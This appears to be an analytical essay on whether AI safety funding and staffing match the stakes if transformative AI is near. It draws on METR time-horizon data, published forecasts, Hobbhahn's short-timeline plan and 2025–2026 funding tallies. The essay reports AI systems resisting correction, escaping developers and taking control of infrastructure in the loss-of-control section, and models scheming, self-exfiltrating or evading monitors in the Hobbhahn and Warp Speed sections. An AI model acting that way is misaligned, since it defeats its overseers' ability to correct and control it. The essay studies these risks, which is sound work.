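# Does the Effort Devoted to AI Safety Match the Stakes if Transformative AI Is Near?

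## Terms, timelines and three meanings of proportionate effort

AI safety is technical, policy and organisational work to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Researchers do this work in universities, non-profits, government institutes and frontier AI companies, which train the most capable models and include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Many people who expect AI to transform the economy within a few years argue that safety work must grow sharply. Whether they are right depends partly on facts, such as how soon the technology will arrive, and partly on what counts as "enough" safety work.

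Alignment is the part of AI safety that tries to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers or users intend. Safety also includes testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting them from theft, and writing laws and company rules. Capability research makes AI systems more powerful. The border between safety and capability research is blurred because a technique that makes a model follow instructions more faithfully also makes it a better product. Any count of safety workers therefore depends on whether work on such techniques is classed as safety.

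Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work as well as skilled humans. Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Because transformative AI is defined by its effects, AGI could exist for years before it becomes transformative, while businesses and governments adapt.

Safety researchers worry most about losing control of AI. In the usual account, a company trains a system that surpasses people at planning, hacking and research, and the training leaves it with aims its developers did not intend. The system resists correction, spreads beyond the company's reach and gains control of money, infrastructure or weapons, until people no longer decide their own future or do not survive. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *AI researchers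 debate what we should do next* (2026) that misaligned AIs will probably be "running the show" in a couple of years unless the companies slow down substantially. Safety work also addresses deliberate misuse, such as a terrorist group using AI to design a pathogen.

### Why a single date misleads

A timeline is a forecast of when AGI or transformative AI will arrive. People often quote one as a year, but a probability distribution is far more useful for deciding how much to do and when. For example, Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind who debated Kokotajlo on Patel's podcast in November 2026, gives a median date of 2040 for full automation, meaning that Erdil thinks it is equally likely to arrive before or after that year. Erdil also gives a 10 to 20 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion within three years, a runaway process in which AI systems improve AI research and so produce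 still better AI systems. On those odds, a research programme that produces results in 2032 has a substantial chance of coming too late, even for someone with a fairly long timeline. A planner who heard only "2040" might miss this risk and conclude that safety researchers have more than a decade.

How a forecast defines AGI matters as much as the probability it gives. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, criticises the definition on the forecasting site Metaculus as too strict in one way and too loose in another. The definition includes robotics, which lags behind, so a system could do remote office work without qualifying. It also leaves out long projects and new scientific insight, so a system could qualify and still be unable to do most remote jobs. Two forecasters who give different years may therefore disagree about AI itself, or may only be using different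 definitions of AGI.

### What METR measures

Much of the argument about short timelines, those of about five years or less, leans on one set of measurements. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, expresses the difficulty of a task as the time a skilled human needs for it. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the organisation pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt its tasks, and for most tasks it takes the geometric mean of their successful times. An AI agent then makes six attempts at each task. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results, which in its usual form amounts to

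chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

where t is the human time for the task, b sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the chance is one half. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

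AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so a time horizon is not the length of time a system can run unattended. METR's tasks have clear instructions and results that a program can check, and METR compares them to work one might give a new hire or a freelancer. An eight-hour horizon therefore does not mean that a model can do a day's work in any office job.

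*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reports that horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. If the trend held, horizons would grow about tenfold in a year, and a model released in November 2027 would succeed half the time at tasks of about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. At the slower 2019 to 2025 rate of a little less than two doublings a year, the figure would be around 100 hours.

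Even people close to the data have underestimated AI progress. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) recalled forecasting in January that the best time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, up from about five for the previous model. The 12-hour estimate had a wide 95 per cent confidence interval, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test suite contained few tasks long enough to challenge the model.

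In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the trend to account for uncertainty in human completion times. The doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The doubling time could also change if stronger professionals attempted the harder tasks, and METR has not published the data needed to test this. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks between about 2 and 30 minutes barely differ in difficulty for AI. A jump from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. This is a reason to be wary of fitting a single trend line to the whole history, but it does not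 explain the recent speed, since today's models are far above that range.

The more serious doubt is whether progress on tidy tasks carries over to ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's trend with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of this gap is unsurprising, because METR itself expects horizons to differ by orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks and has found that agents do worse on messier ones. It is harder to dismiss Naam's finding that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. However, four months at one company is limited evidence, and Naam had little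 comparable data from Anthropic.

### Where forecasts stand in late 2026

Earlier in 2026, Patel would have put superintelligence, AI that surpasses the best humans, at least most of a decade away. But in November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) predicted AI as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and AI at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030.

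AI's progress in mathematics did much to change Patel's mind. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven problems that each carry a million-dollar award. Patel concedes that current systems excel at well-defined problems but show little ability to pose deep new questions. That is a limitation in mathematics, because mathematicians want understanding more than a list of settled conjectures. AI companies, by contrast, want a training recipe that measurably works, and they can test one by experiment without having a theory of why it works. Persistence and a wide knowledge of existing ideas might therefore be enough to automate most of their research.

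The argument depends on the premise that AI research is mostly checkable. The research group Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can verify answers, and warned that other work may not have sped up as much. METR's November tests provide similar evidence. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

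Erdil's longer forecast rests on a separate doubt about an early intelligence explosion. Such an explosion requires AI researchers to keep making large gains from a fixed stock of computing power and roughly fixed data, with each gain helping to produce the next through many orders of magnitude. Erdil thinks the evidence does not justify high confidence that this will happen, while Kokotajlo puts the chance of it happening within three years above 50 per cent.

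Kokotajlo's colleagues have moved closer to that view. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown, meaning roughly that a company would rather keep its AI researchers and dismiss its human ones than have the world's best human team without AI. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028. They were influenced most by a METR report estimating that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues infer that AI has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their own model had given that a chance below 4 per cent. A miss that large is a reason both to shorten timelines and to distrust the model, and they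 could not say with any confidence where it went wrong. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano is nearly as alarmed. Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026) reports his estimate of a one in three chance, if nobody slows down, of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year.

Broader panels expect longer timelines. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, most experts thought AGI would arrive before 2100, with a median date of 2050 if it does. AGI meant a system that outperforms the top tenth of experts on 90 per cent of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human cost. The panel answered in April and May 2026, before the mathematical results that changed Patel's view.

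Earlier arguments for long timelines relied on more basic failures of AI models. In *AI Timelines and National Security*, published in *Lawfare*, Trent Kannegieter (2024) argued that AGI by 2027 was unlikely because language models could not reason, invented facts and would run short of good data. One piece of evidence was that GPT-4 never exceeded 10 per cent accuracy on five-digit arithmetic. That evidence is now out of date, though unreliability remains a problem.

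Most forecasts from the same period have underestimated the pace of AI progress. Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) cites a December 2024 survey in which more than a thousand AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an unsolved problem on the scale of a Millennium Prize. Todd also scored forecasts made in 2025. Most forecasters expected METR's 80 per cent horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress most, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. This record is a good reason to choose a median earlier than the expert panel's 2050. It is a weaker guide to transformative AI as defined above, because most forecasters also correctly expected little effect on output and employment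 by now.

### Ratio, cost-benefit and sufficiency

People who call safety work disproportionately small may be using any of three standards, and they often do not say which.

A ratio compares safety effort with something else. The most common ratios are the number of safety workers to the number of capability workers, and the share of a company's computing power that goes to safety. Ratios are appealing because one can count both sides without estimating any risk, but they have no fixed connection to danger. One safety worker for every four capability workers might be enough if alignment is easy but far too few if it is hard. A company can also improve its ratio by relabelling product work as safety.

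A cost-benefit standard asks whether the last dollar was worth spending. Let P(S) be the probability of catastrophe after spending S dollars on safety, and L the loss from a catastrophe, expressed in dollars. Spending is at its best level when

−P′(S) × L = 1

where P′(S) is the change in probability from one more dollar. Below that level, another dollar would prevent more than a dollar of expected loss. Above it, the dollar would do more good elsewhere. A large risk is not enough to justify a large budget on this standard, because the money must also reduce the risk. If nothing anyone could buy would make alignment more likely to succeed, the right budget is zero, however grim the outlook.

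Effort is sufficient if it will bring the risk below an acceptable level before AGI arrives. Regulators apply this kind of test to nuclear reactors and passenger aircraft. Christiano applies it to AI when he proposes pausing progress in frontier algorithms until security and alignment are ready. Lifland and colleagues also apply it when they judge that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher. Neither judgement would change if safety teams turned out to be large by historical standards, or if the next grant turned out to be poor value.

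The same level of effort can pass one test of proportionality and fail another. Suppose an industry employs 1,000 capability researchers and 250 safety researchers, and everyone knows that AGI is two years away. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent, and society values avoiding it at $1 trillion. The industry satisfies a rule of one safety researcher for every four capability researchers. But suppose that employing 50 more safety researchers for the two years would cost $50 million and cut the chance of catastrophe to 9.9 per cent. That reduction is worth $1 billion, twenty times its cost, so the industry's current effort fails the cost-benefit test badly.

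The industry therefore keeps hiring. Each new group achieves less than the one before, and at 1,000 safety researchers the next $50 million would buy only $50 million of expected benefit. Spending is now optimal, yet the chance of catastrophe has fallen only to about 9.5 per cent. If the public will accept no more than 1 per cent, the effort is still far from sufficient, and closing the gap by hiring would cost more than it is worth. A better method or more time might close it. Kannegieter argued in 2024 that a decade until AGI is also a decade of progress on safety, and that point still holds, although the arguments about GPT-4 have dated.

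If transformative AI is nearer, the ratio of workers doesn't change, but sufficiency is harder to reach because fewer years of work remain. The optimal effort by a cost-benefit standard can rise or fall, because a short timeline makes work that pays off quickly more valuable and slower work less valuable.

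## The argument that short timelines call for much more safety work

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who went on to do alignment research at OpenAI, published the essay *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* in March 2023. So many people online seemed to worry about AI risk, and so much philanthropic money seemed to stand behind them, that an outsider could easily assume somebody had the problem in hand. Aschenbrenner had once assumed this too, and wrote the essay to correct it. It is a polemic, but the reasoning comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

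1. AGI may arrive within a few years.
2. Current alignment methods depend on people judging what a model does, and they will fail once models surpass the people judging them.
3. Very few researchers work on this problem, and most of their work misses the core of it.
4. Machine-learning research can solve it.
5. Society should therefore mount a concentrated effort on the scale of Operation Warp Speed, the US government's programme to develop COVID-19 vaccines in 2020.

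Aschenbrenner said little about when AGI would arrive, writing only that *if* timelines are short, the world is in a lot of trouble. The premise that timelines may be short is now the best supported part of the argument, and it doesn't require confidence that AGI is near. Marius Hobbhahn's *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025) argues that there should be a plan for short timelines if their probability is above about 10 per cent. Even Erdil, whose timeline is fairly long, gives an early intelligence explosion at least that probability.

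### Why human supervision might fail

In 2023 companies aligned their models mainly by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they rated highly. Aschenbrenner agreed that this worked well for the chatbots of the day. But a later model might help run a business and propose a long series of actions and computer code, too complicated for anyone to follow. If the owner can't tell whether the plan breaks the law, their ratings can't teach the model to obey it. The problem is worse if the model designs its own successor, along with a method for aligning that successor. Asking the model whether the method works is useful only if people already know that it answers honestly.

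Supervision becomes impossible on fewer tasks than this argument suggests. AI has overtaken people in parts of mathematics, but people can still supervise its proofs because a computer can check each step. Supervision fails when people can't judge the work and have no other easy way to check it, which is true of much safety work. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff had to judge the designs themselves, and that will stop working if the designs become too sophisticated for them to assess.

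Training on human feedback has had mixed results so far. Hobbhahn found that it had worked better than he would have expected in about 2020, with models inferring what users want and applying their training to new situations. But experiments also showed models that had absorbed their trained values deeply enough to scheme for them, pursuing hidden aims while appearing to cooperate. Good results on models that people can still check are also only weak evidence about models that they can't.

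### How few people, and what they were doing

Aschenbrenner estimated that there were about 300 technical AI safety researchers, "counting generously", compared with perhaps 100,000 people in machine learning. OpenAI, a company of about 400 people, had about 7 on its scalable alignment team, which worked on aligning systems more capable than their overseers. These figures describe early 2023 and are long out of date.

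The ratio was rough even then. The larger number was a guess, supported by the 30,000 people who attended a single machine-learning conference in 2021. It covered all of machine learning, however remote from AGI, while the smaller number covered only specialists. The ratio was about 300 to 1 worldwide but under 60 to 1 at OpenAI, and lower still there when counting only researchers.

The research itself alarmed Aschenbrenner more than the numbers. Paul Christiano's group was looking for mathematical arguments about neural networks, although nearly all progress in the field had come from experiment. Other researchers were trying to reverse-engineer networks, which Aschenbrenner thought was valuable but too slow if AGI was close. Others worked on abstract decision theory, with little connection to real models. The companies planned to use human feedback for as long as it worked, then use smarter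 AI systems to help people supervise and do research. Aschenbrenner thought this was the closest thing to a plausible plan but should have been the fallback.

These criticisms weaken the case for simply hiring more people. If most of the 300 were doing work that wouldn't help, a field ten times larger with the same interests wouldn't help much either. The field lacked promising directions at least as much as it lacked people.

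### From too few people to no plan

Hobbhahn, who works at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for scheming, starts from that shortage in a January 2025 post. He imagines an AI company that fully expects to build AGI by 2027 and will carry out any safety plan he gives it, as long as the plan delays the company by no more than three months. He could not find an adequate plan. He thought other people's lists fell short of the stakes and the companies' published safety frameworks lacked detail. On this view, a company could hire hundreds of safety researchers and still be unprepared, because nobody had worked out what they must finish before AGI arrives.

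Hobbhahn then proposes his own minimum plan. He assumes no scientific breakthroughs, no treaty and no new type of model, so researchers can only improve the tools they already have. The plan has two goals. One is that by the time an AI can replace a top researcher, its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are secure against theft and against the model copying itself out. The other is that the first AI to greatly speed up alignment research, perhaps tenfold, is not scheming successfully. The company could then use that AI to help make its successors safe.

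To reach these goals, Hobbhahn would above all try to keep models reasoning in words that people can read and that reflect the real causes of what the models do. He thinks companies should accept double the running cost for this in ordinary use, and up to five times where the stakes are high. Automated monitors would check both the reasoning and the actions for signs of hidden goals or attempts to gain access. If readable reasoning is lost, the main defence becomes "control", an approach developed by Redwood Research in which engineers assume that the model is scheming and design safeguards that should hold anyway.

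Companies would also need to understand much better how scheming develops, test whether the monitors and safeguards work, and strengthen security. Some security measures take years to build, so companies have to start on them before they seem necessary. Hobbhahn gives lower priority to better alignment training, published safety reasoning, a stricter safety culture, and fundamental research on understanding and supervising models. He wants the fundamental research to continue but thinks it is too risky to rely on with two or three years left.

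Hobbhahn admits that his plan has several gaps. It contains no estimate of the risk or of how much a company should spend on reducing it. Nobody has shown that the defences fail independently, and a model that deceives one monitor may deceive the others too. A company that refuses to wait more than three months may also refuse to pay double for readable reasoning. One commenter added that Hobbhahn assumes governments won't act in time, and so leaves out the work that might make them act, such as briefing senior officials and demonstrating dangerous abilities.

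Another commenter questioned Hobbhahn's claim that a plan missing any one of the top measures would very likely end in catastrophe. Hobbhahn conceded the point and said he meant that the risk would be clearly higher than humanity should accept. A funder could use that standard to judge whether a plan is sufficient, but not to decide which measure to fund next or how much to spend on it.

### "Every field asks for more"

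Hobbhahn's employer studies scheming and builds evaluations. In his plan, Hobbhahn gives both a high priority and asks for significantly more resources for evaluations. The economist Robin Hanson gave a general reason to distrust such requests in the comments on *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk* (2019), a post on the forum LessWrong. He wrote that most people who work in a research area call for more funding for it, so everyone else "can't be in the habit of believing such calls". He would have a few people keep watch on AI risk and would demand better evidence before paying for more.

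The post's author answered that the motive didn't fit, because Christiano could earn more in another line of work and was spending his own money on other people's alignment research, while the author had received only some small prizes for the work. The author admitted to probably being biased in other ways. Selection is one such bias. Most people who go into AI safety thought it important before they started, so their agreement with one another is weaker evidence than it looks. But the same is true of cancer researchers, and cancer research may still deserve more money. Hanson's rule is a good reason to give little weight to the plea itself, but it doesn't bear on the argument behind it.

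The argument from short timelines was weak in 2019. Robin Hanson asked for the best case that AGI was coming soon enough to justify a lot of effort, and the post's author, who favoured urgent work for other reasons, knew of no really good one. Hanson himself didn't think AGI was "remotely close". In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he put it at least a century away and compared early work on AI risk to asking people in the year 1000 to prepare for nuclear war. He thought it would be better to save the money, let it grow and spend it once the problem was clearer. Hanson's *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022) adds that people have usually learned to control a technology from the details of working systems.

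Most of these reasons for waiting have become reasons to act. Hanson said a field should be built just before it is needed, which is now if AGI is a few years away. Researchers have working systems to study, and savings have little time to grow. Hanson's remaining objection is that innovation usually comes in many small steps, so problems appear while there is still time to deal with them. Gradual progress helps less when the steps come this fast, though it still leaves room to learn from earlier systems.

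Hanson's demand for better evidence is still fair. Outsiders can now check much of the case for short timelines against METR's published measurements or the mathematical results of 2026, but they can't yet check the claim that another billion dollars would make AI safer.

### Whether anyone can solve alignment

Aschenbrenner was optimistic for two reasons. First, he thought the failure to solve alignment so far was almost no evidence that it couldn't be solved, because the same quality and amount of effort wouldn't have been enough to build GPT-4 either. Second, researchers could now test ideas on real models, such as a new method that tried to detect whether a model was being honest without relying on human judgements. The first point removes a reason for pessimism, but a problem that few people have seriously attempted may be easy or impossible, and one promising prototype isn't enough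 to tell which.

A commenter under the essay thought that alignment might be impossible even in principle, because people's values conflict, as do the interests of companies and countries, and other animals have interests too, so no AI could be aligned with all of them at once. The commenter also argued that believing in a solution is dangerous, since it encourages the industry to charge ahead and reassures politicians that experts are dealing with the problem. The commenter thought it would be wiser to slow or stop AI development.

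Another commenter agreed that alignment with everyone is probably impossible but argued that it is unnecessary, because a superintelligence that carried out the will of almost any psychologically normal person would still be an acceptable outcome for humans. Aschenbrenner's aim was similarly modest: to build systems that reliably do what their operators tell them. This seems to me the right answer to the argument from conflicting values, though it leaves open who gives the instructions. A third commenter doubted even this modest aim, because a small flaw in a superintelligence's alignment might be fatal.

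Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on alignment, argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that people are not on course to solve it in time and "on the first critical try". He doesn't claim that it is impossible. Much of the disagreement about whether alignment is solvable is therefore about whether it can be solved by a deadline.

Doubt about whether alignment can be solved in time lowers the expected value of safety work but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose a project would return twenty times its cost if alignment is solvable in time and nothing if it isn't. A funder who thinks the odds are even should still expect a return of ten times the cost. The expected return is lower if the project also gives false reassurance that speeds up the industry, because the project then does harm if alignment can't be solved in time.

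### What Operation Warp Speed bought

Aschenbrenner compared AI safety in 2023 to COVID-19 in February 2020, when governments were barely reacting but were weeks away from shutting down whole countries. He likened existing alignment work to a few grants for basic vaccine science and argued that the world needed billion-dollar projects staffed by the best machine-learning researchers.

The vaccine programme was fast. The US government announced it in May 2020, and regulators authorised the first vaccine that December. But most of the money went on late-stage trials, factories and doses. The programme backed six candidates based on three technologies, so it could succeed even if several failed. It paid companies to manufacture doses before their trials had finished, accepting that it might have to throw them away. The government also promised Pfizer $1.95 billion for 100 million doses if regulators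 authorised its vaccine, which removed much of the commercial risk.

Warp Speed paid for much less of the underlying science. Researchers had already learned from related coronaviruses how to stabilise the spike protein used in the vaccines, and Moderna injected its first volunteer in March, two months before Warp Speed began. The programme took designs that might work and ran the remaining steps in parallel. By Aschenbrenner's own account, alignment researchers in 2023 had no designs that might work on superhuman systems.

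The vaccine makers also had a clear test of success, which they could apply without fully understanding the immune response. US regulators wanted a vaccine to prevent at least half of the cases that would otherwise occur. Pfizer gave about 43,000 people either its vaccine or a placebo and counted who fell ill with confirmed COVID-19 from a week after the second dose. The placebo group had 162 cases and the vaccine group had 8, so the vaccine prevented about 95 per cent of cases.

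Alignment has no such trial. In his newsletter *AN 80* (2020), Rohin Shah accepts that researchers usually either solve clean algorithmic problems within ten years or prove them impossible, but he doubts that AI risk is such a problem, because nobody has a good formal statement of it. Researchers also can't wait for failures and count them if a single one might end in human extinction. And a scheming model, unlike a virus, might behave better because it is being tested. Hobbhahn warns that punishing a model for scheming could make it scheme less or hide it better. A simple count of bad behaviour couldn't distinguish the two, because it would fall in both cases.

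Some of the work in Hobbhahn's plan suits the Warp Speed method better. Companies can attack their own security and see whether they get in. In tests of control, one team plays a scheming model and tries to get past safeguards built by another team. The result depends on the rules, since attackers who know every defence and can train against it will almost always win, and researchers haven't settled which rules are realistic. But testers can at least see whether the attackers got through. An emergency programme could fund several rival monitoring systems and keep those that survive attack, much as the government funded several vaccines. Such a programme would be harder to run for aligning superhuman systems, because its managers couldn't tell which projects were succeeding.

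### What more effort would achieve

Even if AGI is near, alignment is solvable and few people work on it, adding more people might not solve it in time. Aschenbrenner's argument also needs the premise that extra effort would noticeably improve the odds before AGI arrives. His essay offers little more in support than the hope that excellent machine-learning researchers would "dramatically multiply" the effort. Short timelines don't support the premise either, since a closer deadline makes a solution more valuable but no easier to find.

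In the comments on *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*, Hanson argued that solving a problem depends mostly on total resources rather than time, so a late push could work if it was large enough. One commenter replied that a thousand times the resources hadn't made science a thousand times faster, perhaps because the easy discoveries are gone, most progress comes from a few exceptional people, or large fields are hard to coordinate. Another pointed out that fifty mediocre physicists couldn't have replaced Einstein, and that fifty Einsteins wouldn't have found general relativity fifty times as fast.

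A third commenter offered a rough guess based on software projects:

output = time × log(number of programmers)

If this held for alignment, growing from 300 researchers to 3,000 would raise output by only about 40 per cent. To make up for losing half the available time, the field would have to grow from 300 people to 90,000, the square of its current size. That is nearly as many people as Aschenbrenner estimates work in all of machine learning.

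The same commenter noted that the sums change if the solution needs a single breakthrough that a small team could make. If each of n independent teams has a chance p of making it, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each team's chance of success, p, is 1 per cent, the chance that at least one team succeeds is about 10 per cent with ten teams and about 63 per cent with a hundred. Halving the time might roughly halve each team's chance, but doubling the number of teams would make up for it. An emergency programme would then be an excellent idea, provided the teams tried different approaches and didn't all share one mistaken assumption.

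Alignment probably contains work of both kinds, along with work that is easier to divide among teams than either formula suggests. For example, a company can have separate teams build separate monitors, and each monitor is useful even if the others fail. But people may need a new idea to supervise systems that surpass them, and then success depends almost entirely on p, each team's chance of finding it. If that chance is 1 in 10,000, a hundred teams together have only about a 1 per cent chance.

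## How much money, labour and research go into AI safety now

The calculations about adding researchers started from Aschenbrenner's estimate of 300 people in early 2023. The field has grown since then, but how much depends on whether one counts dollars, workers or papers. Each count has errors, some large enough to change the overall conclusion.

### Philanthropic money

The largest funder of AI safety is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which mainly gives away the fortune of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. (Field-building means recruiting and training people and supporting the organisations they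 join.) In August 2026 it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

Recipients may take years to spend the money a funder commits. Redwood Research, for example, will receive more than $70 million over two years. Coefficient's largest safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that still has to hire most of the people it needs. If recipients spent every grant evenly over two years, starting in the year it was promised, Coefficient's money would have paid for about $260 million of work in 2025 and would pay for about $675 million in 2026. Spending would still grow rapidly, but the 2026 total would be a third below the headline figure.

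The fullest tally of other funders dates from the summer of 2026. It relies on public information and a good deal of guesswork:

| Funder | Given in 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Macroscopic Ventures | 30 | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 |
| Six smaller funders | about 30 | about 60 |
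| Total | about 555 | about 1,790 |

The tally's 2025 figure for Coefficient is $49 million higher than Coefficient's own. The tally's figure is the sum of public grants from two Coefficient funds, and those grants probably include policy work that Coefficient leaves out of its technical total. Using Coefficient's figure lowers the 2025 total to about $505 million.

The 2026 column is much less certain. Longview advises wealthy donors, and the running total on its website rose by $177 million in the first half of the year. The tally doubles this to estimate the full year, which could be too high if a few large gifts came early. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, plans to give away $1 billion across all its causes. The $250 million in the table is a guess at how much will go to "AI resilience", a programme that also covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and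 the effects of AI on young people. Longview and the OpenAI Foundation make up a third of the expected total, which would be about $1.2 billion without them.

Some of the money is also counted twice. Coefficient gives to BlueDot Impact, which makes small grants of its own. Lightcone Commons, a new fund, gets money from Moskovitz and from Jaan Tallinn, who also funds the Survival and Flourishing Fund. But the six smaller funders together account for only about 3 per cent of the 2026 total, so removing every duplicate among them would change it far less than the choice of what to count as AI safety.

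Even the lower figure is far more than the roughly $9 million the whole field spent in 2017. At the largest funder, staff time to assess grants now limits growth, and money is no longer the obvious shortage.

### Government money

The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests the most powerful models and does its own safety research, is the largest government programme for which figures are easy to find. It received £240 million in the 2025 spending review, according to Osborne Clarke's *Government to invest over £2 billion in the UK's AI ecosystem*. The review set day-to-day budgets for three years, so the institute will have about £80 million a year if it spends the money evenly. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million ($161 million), according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The same package contained £100 million for a laboratory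 that will use AI in biosecurity. That work protects people from dangerous uses of AI but does little to align it.

The institute also leads the Alignment Project, an international fund for research outside government. In February 2026 the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026) announced just over £27 million for about 60 projects in eight countries, an average of about £450,000 each. Only part of this is public money. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, and the other backers include Microsoft, Anthropic, Schmidt Sciences and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. The last two are among the smaller funders in the table above, so adding the whole £27 million to the philanthropic total would count some of it twice.

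Individual grants within the Alignment Project can be small. Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, describes four Canadian projects that will each receive $165,000 for one year, with a possible second year. The Alignment Project is also not yet a regular source of funds. The February announcement promised a second round in the summer, but the UK AI Security Institute now tells applicants in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, although the institute expects to offer other academic grants.

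The United States spends far less through its equivalent body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the standards agency NIST. The *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), which asked congressional appropriators for more, put CAISI's allocation at $10 million of the $55 million for NIST's AI work. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) put CAISI's budget at $11 million and reported a request for $28 million in the 2027 fiscal year, while the administration proposed cutting NIST's total budget from $1.85 billion to $854 million. CAISI also promotes American AI abroad and analyses Chinese models, so some of its budget isn't for safety.

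The British institute and CAISI together probably spend between $120 million and $300 million a year. The range is wide mainly because the UK's extra £120 million may be spent over one year or several. The estimate excludes the European Union's AI Office and any Chinese programmes. Philanthropic pledges and these government budgets come to at most about $2 billion in 2026, not counting what AI companies spend on safety.

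### Who counts as a safety worker

The most detailed headcount is the *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), which estimates that 600 full-time equivalents do technical safety work and 500 do non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. Its author had estimated 300 and 100 in 2022. The author listed every relevant organisation they could find, looked at its team page, LinkedIn profiles and published research, and then made "an intuitive guess" at how many people worked on safety there. The technical list has 70 organisations, three of which have closed. The largest are the UK AI Security Institute with 50 people, Anthropic with 40, METR with 31, and Google DeepMind and Apart Research with 30 each.

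Some of the growth since 2022 may come from a longer list of organisations. The non-technical total rose fivefold in three years, yet the analysis also finds that the field grows by about 30 per cent a year, a rate that would have only slightly more than doubled the total. That rate is also flawed, because the author assumed that each organisation had always been its present size. The historical totals therefore include 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind from its founding in 2010. This assumption makes the early field look too large and its later growth too slow.

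The count goes organisation by organisation, so it may miss a professor who works on making language models honest but runs an ordinary machine-learning laboratory. It also undercounts some organisations and overcounts others. It lists 10 people at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, but someone who works there counted about 18. It lists 25 at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, of whom perhaps a quarter study risks from transformative AI, according to one of the centre's researchers. Overall, the total is probably too low. One reader noticed that the author's revisions always raised earlier totals and suggested that the true number of technical workers in 2025 might be 50 to 100 per cent higher than the count, or between 900 and 1,200. The author replied that a change of method explained part of the revisions.

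The 2025 analysis's figures for AI companies look especially low. It lists 15 technical safety researchers and 10 people in governance at OpenAI. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, the columnist Parmy Olson counted roughly 200 full-time safety staff there in March 2026, and about 373 among the more than 11,000 employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI combined (Olson 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*).

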